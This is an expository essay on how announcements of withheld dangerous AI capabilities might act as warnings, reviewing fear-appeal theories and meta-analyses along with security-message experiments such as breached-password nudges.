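# How public warnings about dangerous AI capabilities affect what people do to protect themselves

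## What these announcements are, and how a warning is supposed to work

In a withheld-capability announcement, an AI developer says publicly that its system can do something dangerous but does not release the model, the method or the findings. The best-known early case is from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence or two with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full one because it was concerned that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. More recent cases are Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the joint statement on encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI issued in December 2026 without naming any of the algorithms at risk.

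Such an announcement explains why a company is not releasing something, and it is also a warning. People who hear a warning may protect themselves, or they may decide that nothing they do will make a difference or that the company is exaggerating for its own ends. Psychologists were studying how people respond to warnings long before AI companies existed. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a danger to persuade people to take a recommended action. Most of their experiments concern health topics such as smoking, cancer screening, HIV, and vaccination. Computer security researchers later borrowed the psychologists' theories.

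### Who hears the announcement, and what they can do

The same announcement reaches people whose powers differ a great deal.

| Audience | What it can do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Install updates, replace breached passwords, treat unexpected messages with suspicion | Updates that software makers write |
| Organisations that run software, such as hospitals and banks | Update many machines, take exposed systems offline, replace old encryption | Fixes and technical details from suppliers |
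| Software makers | Repair the flaw and publish an update | A private report of the flaw from whoever found it |
| Governments | Set deadlines for public agencies and regulated firms, pay for defences, coordinate the response | Confidential briefings |
| Investors | Sell what they hold, or press companies to spend more on security | Whatever becomes public |

Usually only the software maker can repair a flaw at its source. Organisations and individuals then have to install the repair to fix the flaw on their own machines. Selling shares after an announcement protects some of an investor's money but doesn't make anyone's computer safer, so a fall in a share price does not count here as people protecting themselves against the danger.

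Individuals can do more to protect themselves than the table may suggest. Bada, Sasse and Nurse (2019), in *Cyber Security Awareness Campaigns*, point out that home users often have a good deal of control over their exposure, because they choose which sites to visit, which attachments to open and whether to apply updates. These choices help protect them against common attacks, but not against a weakness in their bank's encryption.

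### Three outcomes that a researcher could observe

*Protective action* is an observable step that lowers exposure to the harm, such as installing an update, changing a breached password or replacing an encryption method. Server logs and software version numbers can record it. Researchers have to decide in advance which steps count, since people sometimes protect themselves in other ways. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (Zou, Le and colleagues, 2024) argues that leaving a breached password unchanged can be reasonable when the user has protected the account in another way.

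*Fatalism* is believing that nothing one does will change the outcome, and failing to act because of that belief. To observe it, researchers need to measure both whether a person agrees with a statement of the belief and whether they failed to take an available step that would have helped. A person who does nothing could have missed the warning or thought it irrelevant. The belief may also be accurate, as when a bank customer says that she cannot repair the bank's encryption. She becomes fatalistic only when she stops installing her own updates too. Security researchers have rarely looked for fatalism. Haag, Siponen and Liu (2021), in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research*, reviewed 67 papers and found that only 6% examined any unhelpful ways of coping, such as fatalism, denial, avoidance and wishful thinking.

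*Distrust* is doubt about the honesty, competence or motives of whoever issues the warning. Some questionnaire items by the communication researcher Kim Witte come close to measuring it. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) asked students who had read an AIDS prevention message whether it was "exaggerated" or "overblown", and whether it was meant to manipulate their feelings. She treated agreement as a sign that the reader was fending off fear, but a reader may also agree because the message is exaggerated. The answers don't show which explanation is right, so a study of AI companies would need separate questions about the company and its motives. People can act on a warning they distrust, for example by installing an update even though they think the company is boasting.

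### Protection motivation theory

The psychologist Ronald Rogers published protection motivation theory in 1975 to explain how frightening messages change attitudes. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, combined it with research on self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the recommended action. They tested the combined theory on 153 undergraduate smokers, who read made-up essays on the dangers of smoking. Rogers's own revision that year added the drawbacks of acting and the benefits of not acting. Westcott, Ronan and colleagues (2017), in *Expanding protection motivation theory*, found these additions especially apt for animal owners deciding whether to flee a bushfire. Rogers also widened the theory from fear appeals to any information about a threat.

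As Haag and colleagues set it out, the revised theory runs in this order:

1. Information about a danger arrives. It may be a message, the sight of what happened to somebody else, or the person's own experience.
2. In the *threat appraisal*, the person weighs up carrying on as before. Severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to reach this person) count against carrying on. Any rewards of the present behaviour, such as pleasure or other people's approval, count in its favour.
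3. In the *coping appraisal*, the person weighs up the recommended action. Two beliefs count in its favour: response efficacy, meaning that the action works against the danger, and self-efficacy. Response cost, the time, money and trouble involved, counts against it.
4. The two appraisals together produce a degree of motivation to protect oneself, which researchers usually measure by asking people what they intend to do.
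5. The person acts on the danger, or copes with the feelings, or does some of both. Whatever happens becomes experience for the next appraisal.

The order matters, because Rogers assumed that people must feel some minimum of concern before they will think about remedies. Fear plays only a small, indirect part, by affecting how severe people judge the danger to be. Rogers was mostly interested in what people do after the fear has faded. That focus suits computer security, because an organisation may need years to replace its encryption, and its staff won't stay frightened that long.

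A warning's effect depends on how people combine these beliefs. If they multiply them, someone who thinks the remedy has no chance of working will have no motivation to act, however severe the danger. If they add them, a severe danger can still motivate someone who has little faith in the remedy. Rogers (1985), in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, described a hypothetical danger to 89 undergraduates, varying how unpleasant it was, how probable it was and how well the remedy worked. Their intentions fitted addition, not multiplication. But the experiment was small and the danger imaginary, and the theory includes an exception that is hard to reconcile with simple addition. When people cannot carry out the protective action, making the danger look worse or nearer can leave them feeling helpless and even less likely to protect themselves. Researchers usually cite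 Maddux and Rogers for this boomerang effect.

### The extended parallel process model

In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), Witte presented the extended parallel process model to explain why fear appeals fail as well as why they succeed. The model combines the beliefs about threat and efficacy from Rogers's theory with a distinction the psychologist Howard Leventhal drew in 1970 between *danger control*, which is acting to reduce the danger, and *fear control*, which is managing the fear by avoiding, denying or dismissing the message.

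*Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) says that earlier researchers had put everyone who did not follow the advice into a single "no response" group. Some of those people had ignored the message, but it had frightened others, who were busy dealing with their fear. Although the two groups look alike from outside, the people who ignored the message need to hear that the danger concerns them, while more talk of danger will only make things worse for those who are already afraid.

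In Witte's account, people first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or remote, they go no further, however good the remedy is. If it seems both serious and personal, they then judge the remedy. Those who believe that it works and that they can carry it out turn to danger control, while those who doubt either turn to fear control. The greater the threat seems, the stronger either reaction is.

Witte calls the point where perceived threat exceeds perceived efficacy the *critical point*. People who firmly believe in the remedy never reach it, so making the danger more vivid keeps increasing their motivation. People who don't believe in the remedy at all pass the critical point almost as soon as they feel threatened. People in between feel able to cope as the threat grows, until it suddenly looks insurmountable and they stop trying to deal with the danger and start managing their fear. A company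 that makes its warning more alarming without saying more about the remedy could push these people past the critical point.

To find out which side of the point an audience is on, Witte proposed a subtraction:

discriminating value = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

She illustrated it with a made-up respondent who answers eight questions about AIDS on scales from 1 to 7. The four answers about threat add up to 22. If the four answers about condoms add up to 7, subtracting the threat score gives −15, and she expects fear control. If they add up to 23, the result is +1, and she expects danger control, even though the person finds the disease just as threatening.

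When she applied this to real data, she first standardised the scores, expressing each person's answers as a distance from the group's average. The standardised scores therefore average zero, and a group will tend to split into two fairly even halves. The splits in her two pilot studies were 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. The method can identify the people who are more prone to fear control than others in their group, but it cannot show that nearly everyone in an audience has given up, which is what a company about to issue a warning would most want to know.

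Witte's model predicts that people will act when threat and efficacy are both high, and that the other combinations will work about equally badly. If the two effects simply added together, a high level of either one should help somewhat. Ferrara and colleagues, including Witte, report that when Witte and Mike Allen pooled the trials in 2000, adding the two effects fitted the results better than her model did.

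### Does more fear help?

Neither theory directly settles how frightening a warning should be. On the linear view, the more fear a message depicts, the more people it persuades. On the curvilinear view, persuasion increases until fear reaches a moderate level and then falls, because people turn away from or disparage a message that is too frightening.

The curvilinear view comes from the drive model, which the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley developed in the 1950s. They treated fear as a drive, like hunger or thirst. A frightened person looks for relief and learns whatever response brings it. If the recommended action brings relief, the person adopts it. If the fear stays high, the person finds relief another way, such as by deciding that the danger is not real. Janis later suggested that the best level of fear differs from person to person, so a message that is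 about right for a calm reader is too frightening for an anxious one.

This is hard to test because what one researcher calls moderate fear, another may call mild. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015), therefore compared high with moderate fear only in experiments that had used several levels. They found partial support for the linear view and none for the curvilinear one. Such results are usually reported as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). The average *d* for fear appeals in their analysis was 0.29, which means that, if scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received the fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

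Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, object that such experiments show only whether people who are more frightened than others are also more persuaded. On the whole, they are. But Hovland and his colleagues had claimed that each person's fear rises as the message describes the danger and falls when it presents the remedy, and that the fall persuades them. To test that, a researcher has to measure the same person's fear before, during and after the message. Shen and Dillard did so with existing data on a message that urged people to get a flu vaccination. They found that the rise and fall of fear predicted persuasion, and that people who were afraid of needles followed a different curve. *Threat appeals and persuasion*, a later experiment, found that a similar rise and fall predicted a change in people's intention to floss.

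The two findings are compatible. People who are more frightened by a message may well be more persuaded than people who are less frightened, while each person still needs some relief before the message ends. If so, a warning that never relieves the fear it raises is a bigger concern than one that raises a lot of fear. But floss and flu vaccination are cheap, familiar remedies, which makes relief easy to supply. It is unclear whether the same curve would appear for a danger without an obvious remedy.

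Alarming words do not always frighten readers, either. Shen and Dillard distinguish threat, which is in the message, from fear, which the reader may or may not feel. They cite an earlier study of public service announcements about AIDS in which only two thirds of the fear appeals produced any fear. Haag and colleagues know of only one study that used brain scans to look for fear of computer security warnings, and it found none.

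### A leaked password, worked through both theories

Suppose a shop writes to a customer to say that thieves have copied its password file, including her password, and that she should change it.

Under protection motivation theory, she first assesses the danger. Severity depends on what the thieves could do with the password, which may be more than she thinks. Zou and colleagues describe how attackers try stolen credentials in automated logins on many other sites, so a leak from a shop can open an e-mail account. Susceptibility depends on whether she used the same password anywhere else, and whether she believes anyone would bother with her. She weighs the danger against the reward of doing nothing, which is keeping a password she can remember.

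If she is concerned enough to go on, she considers whether a new password will keep the thieves out and whether she can change it. A new password will protect her account on the shop's site, but it will protect her accounts on other sites only if she changes it there too. Some participants in Zou and colleagues' experiment had forgotten the password they were supposed to change, and others discovered that they had no account with the breached site. Changing a password also takes a few minutes and gives her one more thing to remember. A notice can address either the threat or the remedy. Zou and colleagues call a passage about the consequences a *threat appeal* and a passage of instructions a *coping appeal*.

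Witte's model sorts the shop's customers by how they respond to the message. One has not bought anything there for years and has never reused the password. She sees no threat and deletes the message. Another is alarmed, knows where the settings page is, and changes the password that evening. A third is just as alarmed, but believes that criminals already have everything about him and that a new password will leak like the old one. He may stop opening such messages, or decide that the shop is exaggerating to protect itself. The shop can't tell him from the first customer in its records, because neither changed the password.

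A warning can also fail because a customer goes through the whole appraisal, fully intends to change the password, and never gets round to it. Researchers call this the intention-behaviour gap. Zou and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of experiments in which a medium-to-large change in intentions led to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. Much of the research on warnings measures intentions, so it probably makes warnings look more useful than they are.

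### Why a withheld capability is an unusual warning

The shop's notice gives the customer nearly everything she needs, because it names the account and she is both the person at risk and the one who can fix the problem. A company that announces a withheld capability usually cannot offer that. Westcott and colleagues note that the theory applies to threats with an effective remedy that the person can carry out. If the remedy is a repair that a software maker has not finished, the threat does not meet that condition for most readers of the announcement.

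Secrecy leaves readers with less evidence for these beliefs. They have to trust the company about how severe the danger is, because they cannot inspect the model or the findings. They cannot judge their own susceptibility if the company does not say which products are at risk. They also cannot tell whether a precaution works against a flaw nobody has described. There may be good reasons for the secrecy, since details that would help defenders could also help attackers. But it removes much of what makes a warning effective under both theories.

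Witte drew on the psychologist Paul Slovic's finding that people sort hazards by how much they dread them and how well they understand them. Dreaded hazards are uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, and poorly understood ones are new, invisible and slow to show their harm. Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste score high on both counts. Witte proposed that people see such hazards as a great threat about which they can do little, a combination she expects to lead to fear control. She matched the two theories informally and admitted that the fit was imperfect, but an unreleased AI system that can break into computers seems to belong in the same group.

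After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. Witte cites a poll from two places near French nuclear power stations, where about 11% of people wanted information on the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened. A further 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the consequences of exposure to radioactivity. The poll didn't measure what people would have done with this information, but it suggests that officials were talking about the size of the danger when most people wanted to know what could be done about it. An AI company that describes at length what its model can break is open to the same criticism.

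The opposite failure, in which people ignore a warning, is just as possible. In 1988 American health officials urged most households to test for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and causes lung cancer. The test was cheap and the problem fairly easy to fix, but few people responded. People thought their own homes had less radon than average and that the gas was not very dangerous anyway. Those who did think it was a serious problem in their own home were more inclined to test. Someone who reads that an AI system has found flaws in unnamed software may similarly think it sounds bad but doubt that it affects their own computer.

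The difficulty varies by audience. A software maker that receives a private report knows which product is affected and how the attack works, and it has engineers who can write the repair, so the public announcement adds little for that company. The hospital that runs the software may know only that an update is coming. Its patients hear the same news but cannot help with the repair, and without the details, their response depends largely on whether they believe the company.

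## Experiments on frightening messages: what the meta-analyses found

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which one group receives a frightening message, or "fear appeal", and another receives a milder message or none. Few of these experiments are big enough to settle much alone, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. They convert the results to a common scale and average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Research teams have disagreed about which experiments to include, which is a large part of why some of them think frightening people nearly always helps and others think it rarely does.

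### The largest meta-analysis

The average effect of 0.29 mentioned earlier comes from Tannenbaum and colleagues, who searched two research databases up to February 2015, asked other researchers for unpublished data, and found 430 potentially relevant reports. They kept only experiments in which researchers varied how frightening the message was and included a comparison group that saw no message, a neutral message or a less frightening one. Each experiment also had to measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour in both groups and report enough statistics to calculate an effect size. That left 127 articles, about 9% of them unpublished, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The team looked for signs that studies with disappointing results were missing and found none.

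The participants were 23 years old on average and two thirds of them were female. University students made up 145 of the 248 samples.

The messages raised fear much more than they persuaded people. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the group that saw the more frightening message scored one standard deviation higher on fear (*d* = 1.00), but the effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour in those same samples was only 0.30. The gap was wider for road safety. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments and found that threatening messages made people much more afraid, with a correlation of 0.64. The 27 driving-safety samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, however, had an average effect of 0.11, and the data are compatible with no effect.

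Making an already frightening message more frightening doesn't seem to help. Across the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, the difference in effect between high and moderate fear was −0.05. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from −0.34 to 0.24. That range allows for a modest benefit or a modest harm, but the result gives a company no reason to make a warning as alarming as possible.

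### What an effect of 0.29 amounts to

Suppose people's readiness to take some precaution follows a bell curve, and the readiest 20% would take it without a fear appeal. If the fear appeal raises everyone's readiness by 0.29 standard deviations, about 29% would take the precaution. The gain depends on the starting share, so 5% would rise to about 9%, and 50% to about 61%.

Tannenbaum and colleagues used a slightly different conversion for experiments that reported odds, dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81. With this conversion, an effect size of 0.29 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7, which turns 20% into roughly 30%, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

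A bigger problem is that when an experiment measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour, Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged the three effects into one. A message that improved attitudes by 0.6 and did nothing for intentions or behaviour would count as 0.2. Most experiments measured only one of the three, and only about 70 of the 248 samples in their table include any measure of behaviour. Some of those measures were medical records or direct observation, but others were questions such as whether the participant had sought help after seeing the message.

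Tannenbaum and colleagues combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour partly because the three were closely correlated in the samples that measured all of them. They also cite the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, who reviewed 29 meta-analyses and found that the message that did better on attitudes also tended to do better on intentions and behaviour. This is a good reason to trust the combined score when comparing two kinds of message. The score is less useful for predicting how many people will act, so the nine extra people in a hundred are best read as an optimistic estimate.

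### Which messages worked better

Tannenbaum and colleagues also sorted the experiments by what the message contained and what it asked people to do. In the table below, an efficacy statement is any assurance that the recommended action works or that the reader can carry it out. The last column shows the result of the bell-curve conversion for a group in which 20% would have acted anyway.

| Message or advice | Samples | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval | Share who act, starting from 20% |
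|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 34% |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 26% |
| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 78 | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 33% |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 20 | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 34% |
| Stresses severity only | 125 | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 27% |
| Stresses neither | 17 | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 24% |
| Recommends a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 34% |
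| Recommends a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 26% |

Messages with an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of messages without one. Messages that advised doing something once, such as getting vaccinated, also had about twice the effect of messages that advised doing something repeatedly, such as exercising. Fear appeals worked slightly better in samples with more women. It made no clear difference whether the advice was to look for a problem, as in cancer screening, or to prevent one.

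These comparisons are between experiments that also differ in other ways. Vaccination studies, for example, use different participants, settings and messages from exercise studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their analysis is correlational, so it does not prove that turning a repeated action into a one-time action would double a warning's effect.

Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.42. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility had a clearer effect on behaviour, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.63. A company that says its model can break into important software, but not whose software, is mostly describing severity. This evidence suggests that such a warning may well convince readers that the matter is serious, but it is much less clear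 that they will act to protect themselves.

### The argument over whether fear appeals backfire

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals fail in very few circumstances, and that nobody has identified any in which they backfire. Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013).

Peters and colleagues objected that most of the experiments could not test the theories behind fear appeals. If a threat motivates only people who believe in the remedy, a researcher has to vary the threat and the belief separately, which takes four groups. Two groups get a strong threat and two get a weak one, and in each pair one group gets a promising remedy and the other a doubtful one. Peters and colleagues accepted only experiments that used this design and measured behaviour, and six studies qualified.

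In those six studies, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). If 20% of people would otherwise act, the first effect would raise that to about 30% and the second to about 45%. Peters and colleagues advised using threatening messages only after a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy.

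Other researchers have described this result in different ways. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite it as an example of negative effects. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, cite it as a null result because the average effect on behaviour, 0.11, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Peters and colleagues emphasise that threat and efficacy work in combination. They report that the threat had no effect on people with low efficacy, which does not show that it harmed them.

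The case for harm rests more on an older meta-analysis. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones, but also that fear appeals provoked defensive reactions, such as avoiding or resisting the message. These reactions were greatest when a strong fear appeal came with a weak efficacy message.

Both findings can be true, because Tannenbaum and colleagues counted attitudes, intentions and behaviour but not defensive reactions. By their measure, a message backfires only if people end up further from the recommended action than the comparison group. A smoker who is so alarmed by a leaflet that he throws it away and refuses to read another, but smokes exactly as much as before, is recorded as unchanged. So is a computer user who was never going to install an update and, after a frightening announcement, decides that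 updates are pointless. Fatalism of this kind could be quite common without producing a negative result.

*Reactions to threatening health messages* (Ten Hoor, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes earlier experiments in which readers rated a highly threatening booklet less favourably than a mild one, and in which the threatening booklet lowered how much risk they thought they faced. Ten Hoor and colleagues asked other people to predict these results. Those people correctly expected the threatening booklet to cause more anxiety, but wrongly expected it to get better ratings and raise perceived risk. People who write company announcements may be no better at predicting how readers will react.

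*Misinformation lingers in memory* describes another example, in which the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues showed people images of sick children to emphasize the dangers of not vaccinating. The images strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. That experiment is not among the 248 samples.

The two sides also mean different things by low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without an efficacy statement. People who see no such statement can still rely on what they already know, and most people know that condoms help prevent HIV. In many four-group experiments, by contrast, the low-efficacy message casts doubt on the remedy. In one by Smerecnik and Ruiter, as Bigsby and Albarracín describe it, some participants read that condoms can prevent HIV infection and others read that infection is possible even with a condom. In Tannenbaum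 and colleagues' table, the fear appeal had an effect of 0.76 on intentions in the high-efficacy group and −0.19 in the low-efficacy group.

An experiment by Smalec and Klingle on getting people with bulimia to seek help had a still wider gap. The effect of the stronger threat on behaviour was 1.40 when the message said that asking for help would be easy, and −0.60 when it said that asking would be hard. These look like the reversals that the theories predict, but each bulimia figure comes from 22 people and each HIV figure from 30, and results from samples that small can vary widely by chance.

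Dozens of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis had negative effects. Chance would produce some of these, but the researchers estimated that it could not explain about 85% of the variation between samples. Fear appeals evidently work much better in some settings than in others, but none of the features the researchers coded identified a group of experiments with a reliably negative average effect.

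There is therefore only weak evidence that frightening messages make people less likely to act, but much better evidence that they work less well on people who doubt the remedy. Both camps accept this second point, and Tannenbaum and colleagues cite Peters and colleagues in support of it. They still disagree about whether the effect on doubters is small, zero or negative.

### The exchange of 2018

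The dispute intensified when Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that confronting people with the consequences of their behaviour changes it only under "specific, rare circumstances". They argued that people whose efficacy is low react defensively instead.

Much of the dispute concerned frightening pictures on cigarette packets. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, Kok and colleagues were not persuaded by studies that found the pictures beneficial, because those studies had not taken smokers' self-efficacy into account. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven replies, including one co-written by Dolores Albarracín, who had also worked on the 2015 meta-analysis. The critics complained that Kok and colleagues had taken a one-sided view of the literature. Practitioners also disagreed. The American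 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favoured fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a campaign group, thought them ineffective.

Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, took Kok and colleagues' case to rest mainly on the claim that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals changing health behaviour without high self-efficacy. If so, the case is weaker than it seems, because Peters and colleagues had found only six studies that met their standards, and so few studies could easily miss a small benefit.

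The evidence critics favour also has a gap, because even if pictures on packets lead more smokers to quit on average, the ones who quit may all have been fairly confident that they could. This uncertainty matters more to an AI company than to a health ministry. The ministry wants the total number of smokers to fall and can offer other help to those who don't quit. Many of the people who hear an AI company's announcement have little power over the danger, so for them the effect on people with low efficacy matters more than the overall average.

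### Which kind of reassurance helps

Most theorists recommended assuring readers both that the remedy works and that they can carry it out. Earlier meta-analyses had mostly combined the two assurances or examined only one, and Bigsby and Albarracín tried to separate them. They started from Tannenbaum and colleagues' list of studies, searched for new ones up to September 2019, and excluded experiments that measured only attitudes. This left 158 comparisons from 84 papers, covering 19,736 people.

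The overall effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.31, close to the earlier figure. Messages that said the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not say whether it works. Assuring readers that they could take the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with the assurance, 0.31 without). Combining the two kinds of assurance produced no extra benefit.

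Those comparisons are between different experiments, so Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at the 15 papers in which the researchers had varied the efficacy information themselves. Everyone in this analysis saw the highly frightening version of the message. The efficacy information had a large effect, averaging 0.79 across 2,166 people. If 20% of readers would act on a frightening message alone, an effect that size would raise the figure to about 48%. Information about the remedy alone had almost as large an effect (0.73) as information about both the remedy and the reader's ability (0.81).

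Peters and colleagues found a similar figure, 0.71, for the same kind of comparison, but the two teams drew on much the same literature, so their results don't independently confirm each other. Both figures are more than twice the usual effect of making a message more frightening. They may overstate what a company could gain by adding a sentence about the remedy, because some of the comparison groups had read that the remedy was ineffective or difficult, which could have discouraged them and widened the gap.

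This does not show that self-efficacy is unimportant, because two thirds of the comparisons involved messages that didn't mention it. Only one of the 84 papers, by Wurtele and Maddux, varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy, and its results were erratic. In that exercise experiment, the fear appeal had its largest effect (1.42) on women who read no efficacy message and its smallest (−0.11) on women who read only that they were capable of exercising. Each comparison included 40 women.

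Telling people that they can do something doesn't necessarily make them believe it. Bigsby and Albarracín cite a 2014 meta-analysis by the psychologist Paschal Sheeran and colleagues, who sorted experiments by whether participants' beliefs changed. Interventions that raised only response efficacy, the belief that an action works, had an effect of 0.38 on intentions and behaviour. Those that also raised self-efficacy, people's confidence that they can take the action, had an effect of 0.98, but that figure comes from only seven experiments, not all of which used fear appeals. One reading is that self-efficacy helps a good deal, but that a reassuring sentence is a poor way to raise it. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that the self-efficacy messages in these experiments may have been weaker.

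The difficulty of the task probably matters too. Most adults already know how to get a vaccination or install an update, so telling them it is easy adds little. Replacing encryption throughout a bank is much harder for its engineers, and no experiment in these meta-analyses tested a task like it.

### Newer reviews

Recent work has added many more experiments, but evidence about behaviour is still scarce. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles, 42 from 2020 or later. Fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes and intentions, and made them more likely to look for information and to recommend vaccination to others. The effects were stronger on early responses, such as paying attention to the message, than on intentions.

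Only one of the 54 articles measured whether people got vaccinated. In that experiment, Sato and Takasaki used a flipchart to tell people about tetanus vaccination, and some versions included a fear appeal. The fear appeal made no difference to how many people were vaccinated. One null result on one vaccine doesn't show that fear appeals never change behaviour, but the only direct test did not show the benefit that the questionnaires would have suggested.

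A 2025 meta-analysis, *Motivational effectiveness of prosocial public health messaging to reduce respiratory infection risk*, also has no pooled result for actual behaviour, because no trial that measured it met the criteria for pooling. It covers messages about mask wearing, social distancing and similar precautions, some appealing to the reader's own safety and others to the safety of loved ones or the public. The effects on intentions were tiny. Messages about loved ones had the largest effect, 0.09, which would raise a rate of 20% to about 23%. The messages were not necessarily fear appeals, so these results do not contradict the figure of 0.29, but they suggest that a typical public health message may achieve less than one would expect from the fear-appeal literature.

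Another recent set of meta-analyses, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), covers the anger and counter-arguments that arise when people feel pressured by a message. People who became angrier were less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23), as were people who had more negative thoughts about the message (−0.18). These correlations do not show that anger made people harder to persuade, because people who already disagreed may have become angry for that reason. Describing the losses from ignoring advice made people no angrier than describing the gains from following it, so a warning can apparently emphasize bad consequences without provoking extra anger.

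### How far the results carry over to AI announcements

None of these meta-analyses includes an announcement about a withheld AI capability, so applying them to one means extrapolating, mostly from experiments about health. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, 202 samples concerned a health outcome and 43 did not. The average effects were nearly the same, 0.28 for health outcomes and 0.31 for the others, so there is no sign that fear appeals work only for health.

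Frightening messages may have less effect when one person can do little to reduce the danger. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 across 11 comparisons on environmental messages, compared with more than 0.5 for cancer and for vaccines and other diseases. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 for messages about the environment and society. A weakness in the world's encryption is probably more like an environmental problem than like skin cancer, because a careful person is still exposed to what everyone else does.

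In nearly every trial, the researchers chose an action that participants could take themselves, because otherwise they would have had nothing to measure. Messages that called the recommended action ineffective or difficult were the closest equivalent to a warning about a flaw that only a software maker can repair. Such messages are rare, partly because researchers consider it unethical to undermine people's confidence in a health precaution. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons with discouraging information about the recommended action and 10 with discouraging information about the reader's ability to take it, which they considered too few to support any conclusion.

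Participants in an experiment read the message because a researcher gives it to them, usually once, and they answer questions soon afterwards. Where Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded the timing, about 80% of samples had their outcomes measured on the same day. In contrast, people will hear many AI warnings over the years it takes to replace encryption. In all three of the small experiments in their table that varied how often people saw a fear appeal, the effect was lower with more exposures. In one, it fell from 0.22 after one exposure to 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. Each of those comparisons included only about 30 people, so this is only weak evidence that repetition makes a warning less effective.

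Many of the trial messages took the form of public service announcements from sources with little to sell, but an AI company that describes how powerful its unreleased model is may also be advertising it. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspected that fear appeals from self-interested sources such as corporations would work less well, but they could not check because most of the experiments did not describe the source in enough detail.

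Three of the experiments in their table compared a more credible source with a less credible one. An experiment by Umeh found a slightly larger effect for the credible source (0.25 against 0.06), while one by de Hoog and colleagues found a slightly smaller one (0.25 against 0.41). The largest difference was in an experiment that Fukada published in 1975, in which women read a message urging them to get tested for syphilis. With an efficacy statement, the fear appeal had an effect of 0.89 when the source was credible and 0.31 when it was not. Without an efficacy statement, the effects were 0.58 and −0.19. Each comparison included only 76 women, so the negative figure could easily be due to chance. A sceptical reader of an AI company's announcement may likewise see a doubtful source and no assurance that the remedy works.

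## Experiments on security messages: threats, instructions and both together

Security researchers have also run experiments on warnings, using actions closer to those an AI company might recommend, such as changing a password or logging out of a website. Some of these experiments separate the description of the danger from the instructions for dealing with it, which real warnings usually combine.

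### Four versions of the same advice

Participants in the password experiment by Zou and colleagues faced a real danger. Researchers can't easily fake a data breach ethically, and a company that lets them experiment on its customers after a real one may run into legal trouble. Zou and colleagues therefore used Have I Been Pwned, a database of leaked accounts that the security expert Troy Hunt maintains. In August 2022 it covered 622 breached websites and more than 11 billion accounts. The researchers looked up e-mail addresses provided by people in the United States, and those whose address appeared in a suitable password breach could take part. Each participant saw one of their own breaches, picked at random. The breaches were five years old on average, and 82% of participants had not known that theirs affected them.

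The researchers varied the threat appeal and the coping appeal in a 2×2 design. All four groups saw details of the breach and a recommendation to change the password. The control group saw nothing else, while the other three also saw a threat appeal, a coping appeal or both.

In the threat appeal, the researchers warned that criminals could steal personal information, impersonate the reader or buy things in the reader's name. They explained that automated programs try stolen passwords on hundreds of accounts within seconds, so readers were at risk "regardless of whether you are a promising target or not", and that an old breach is still dangerous. In the coping appeal, they said that a new password would stop criminals from using the old one and that changing it "only takes a few minutes". They listed the steps and included a link to the site, advice on choosing a strong password and a suggestion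 for readers who could not log in.

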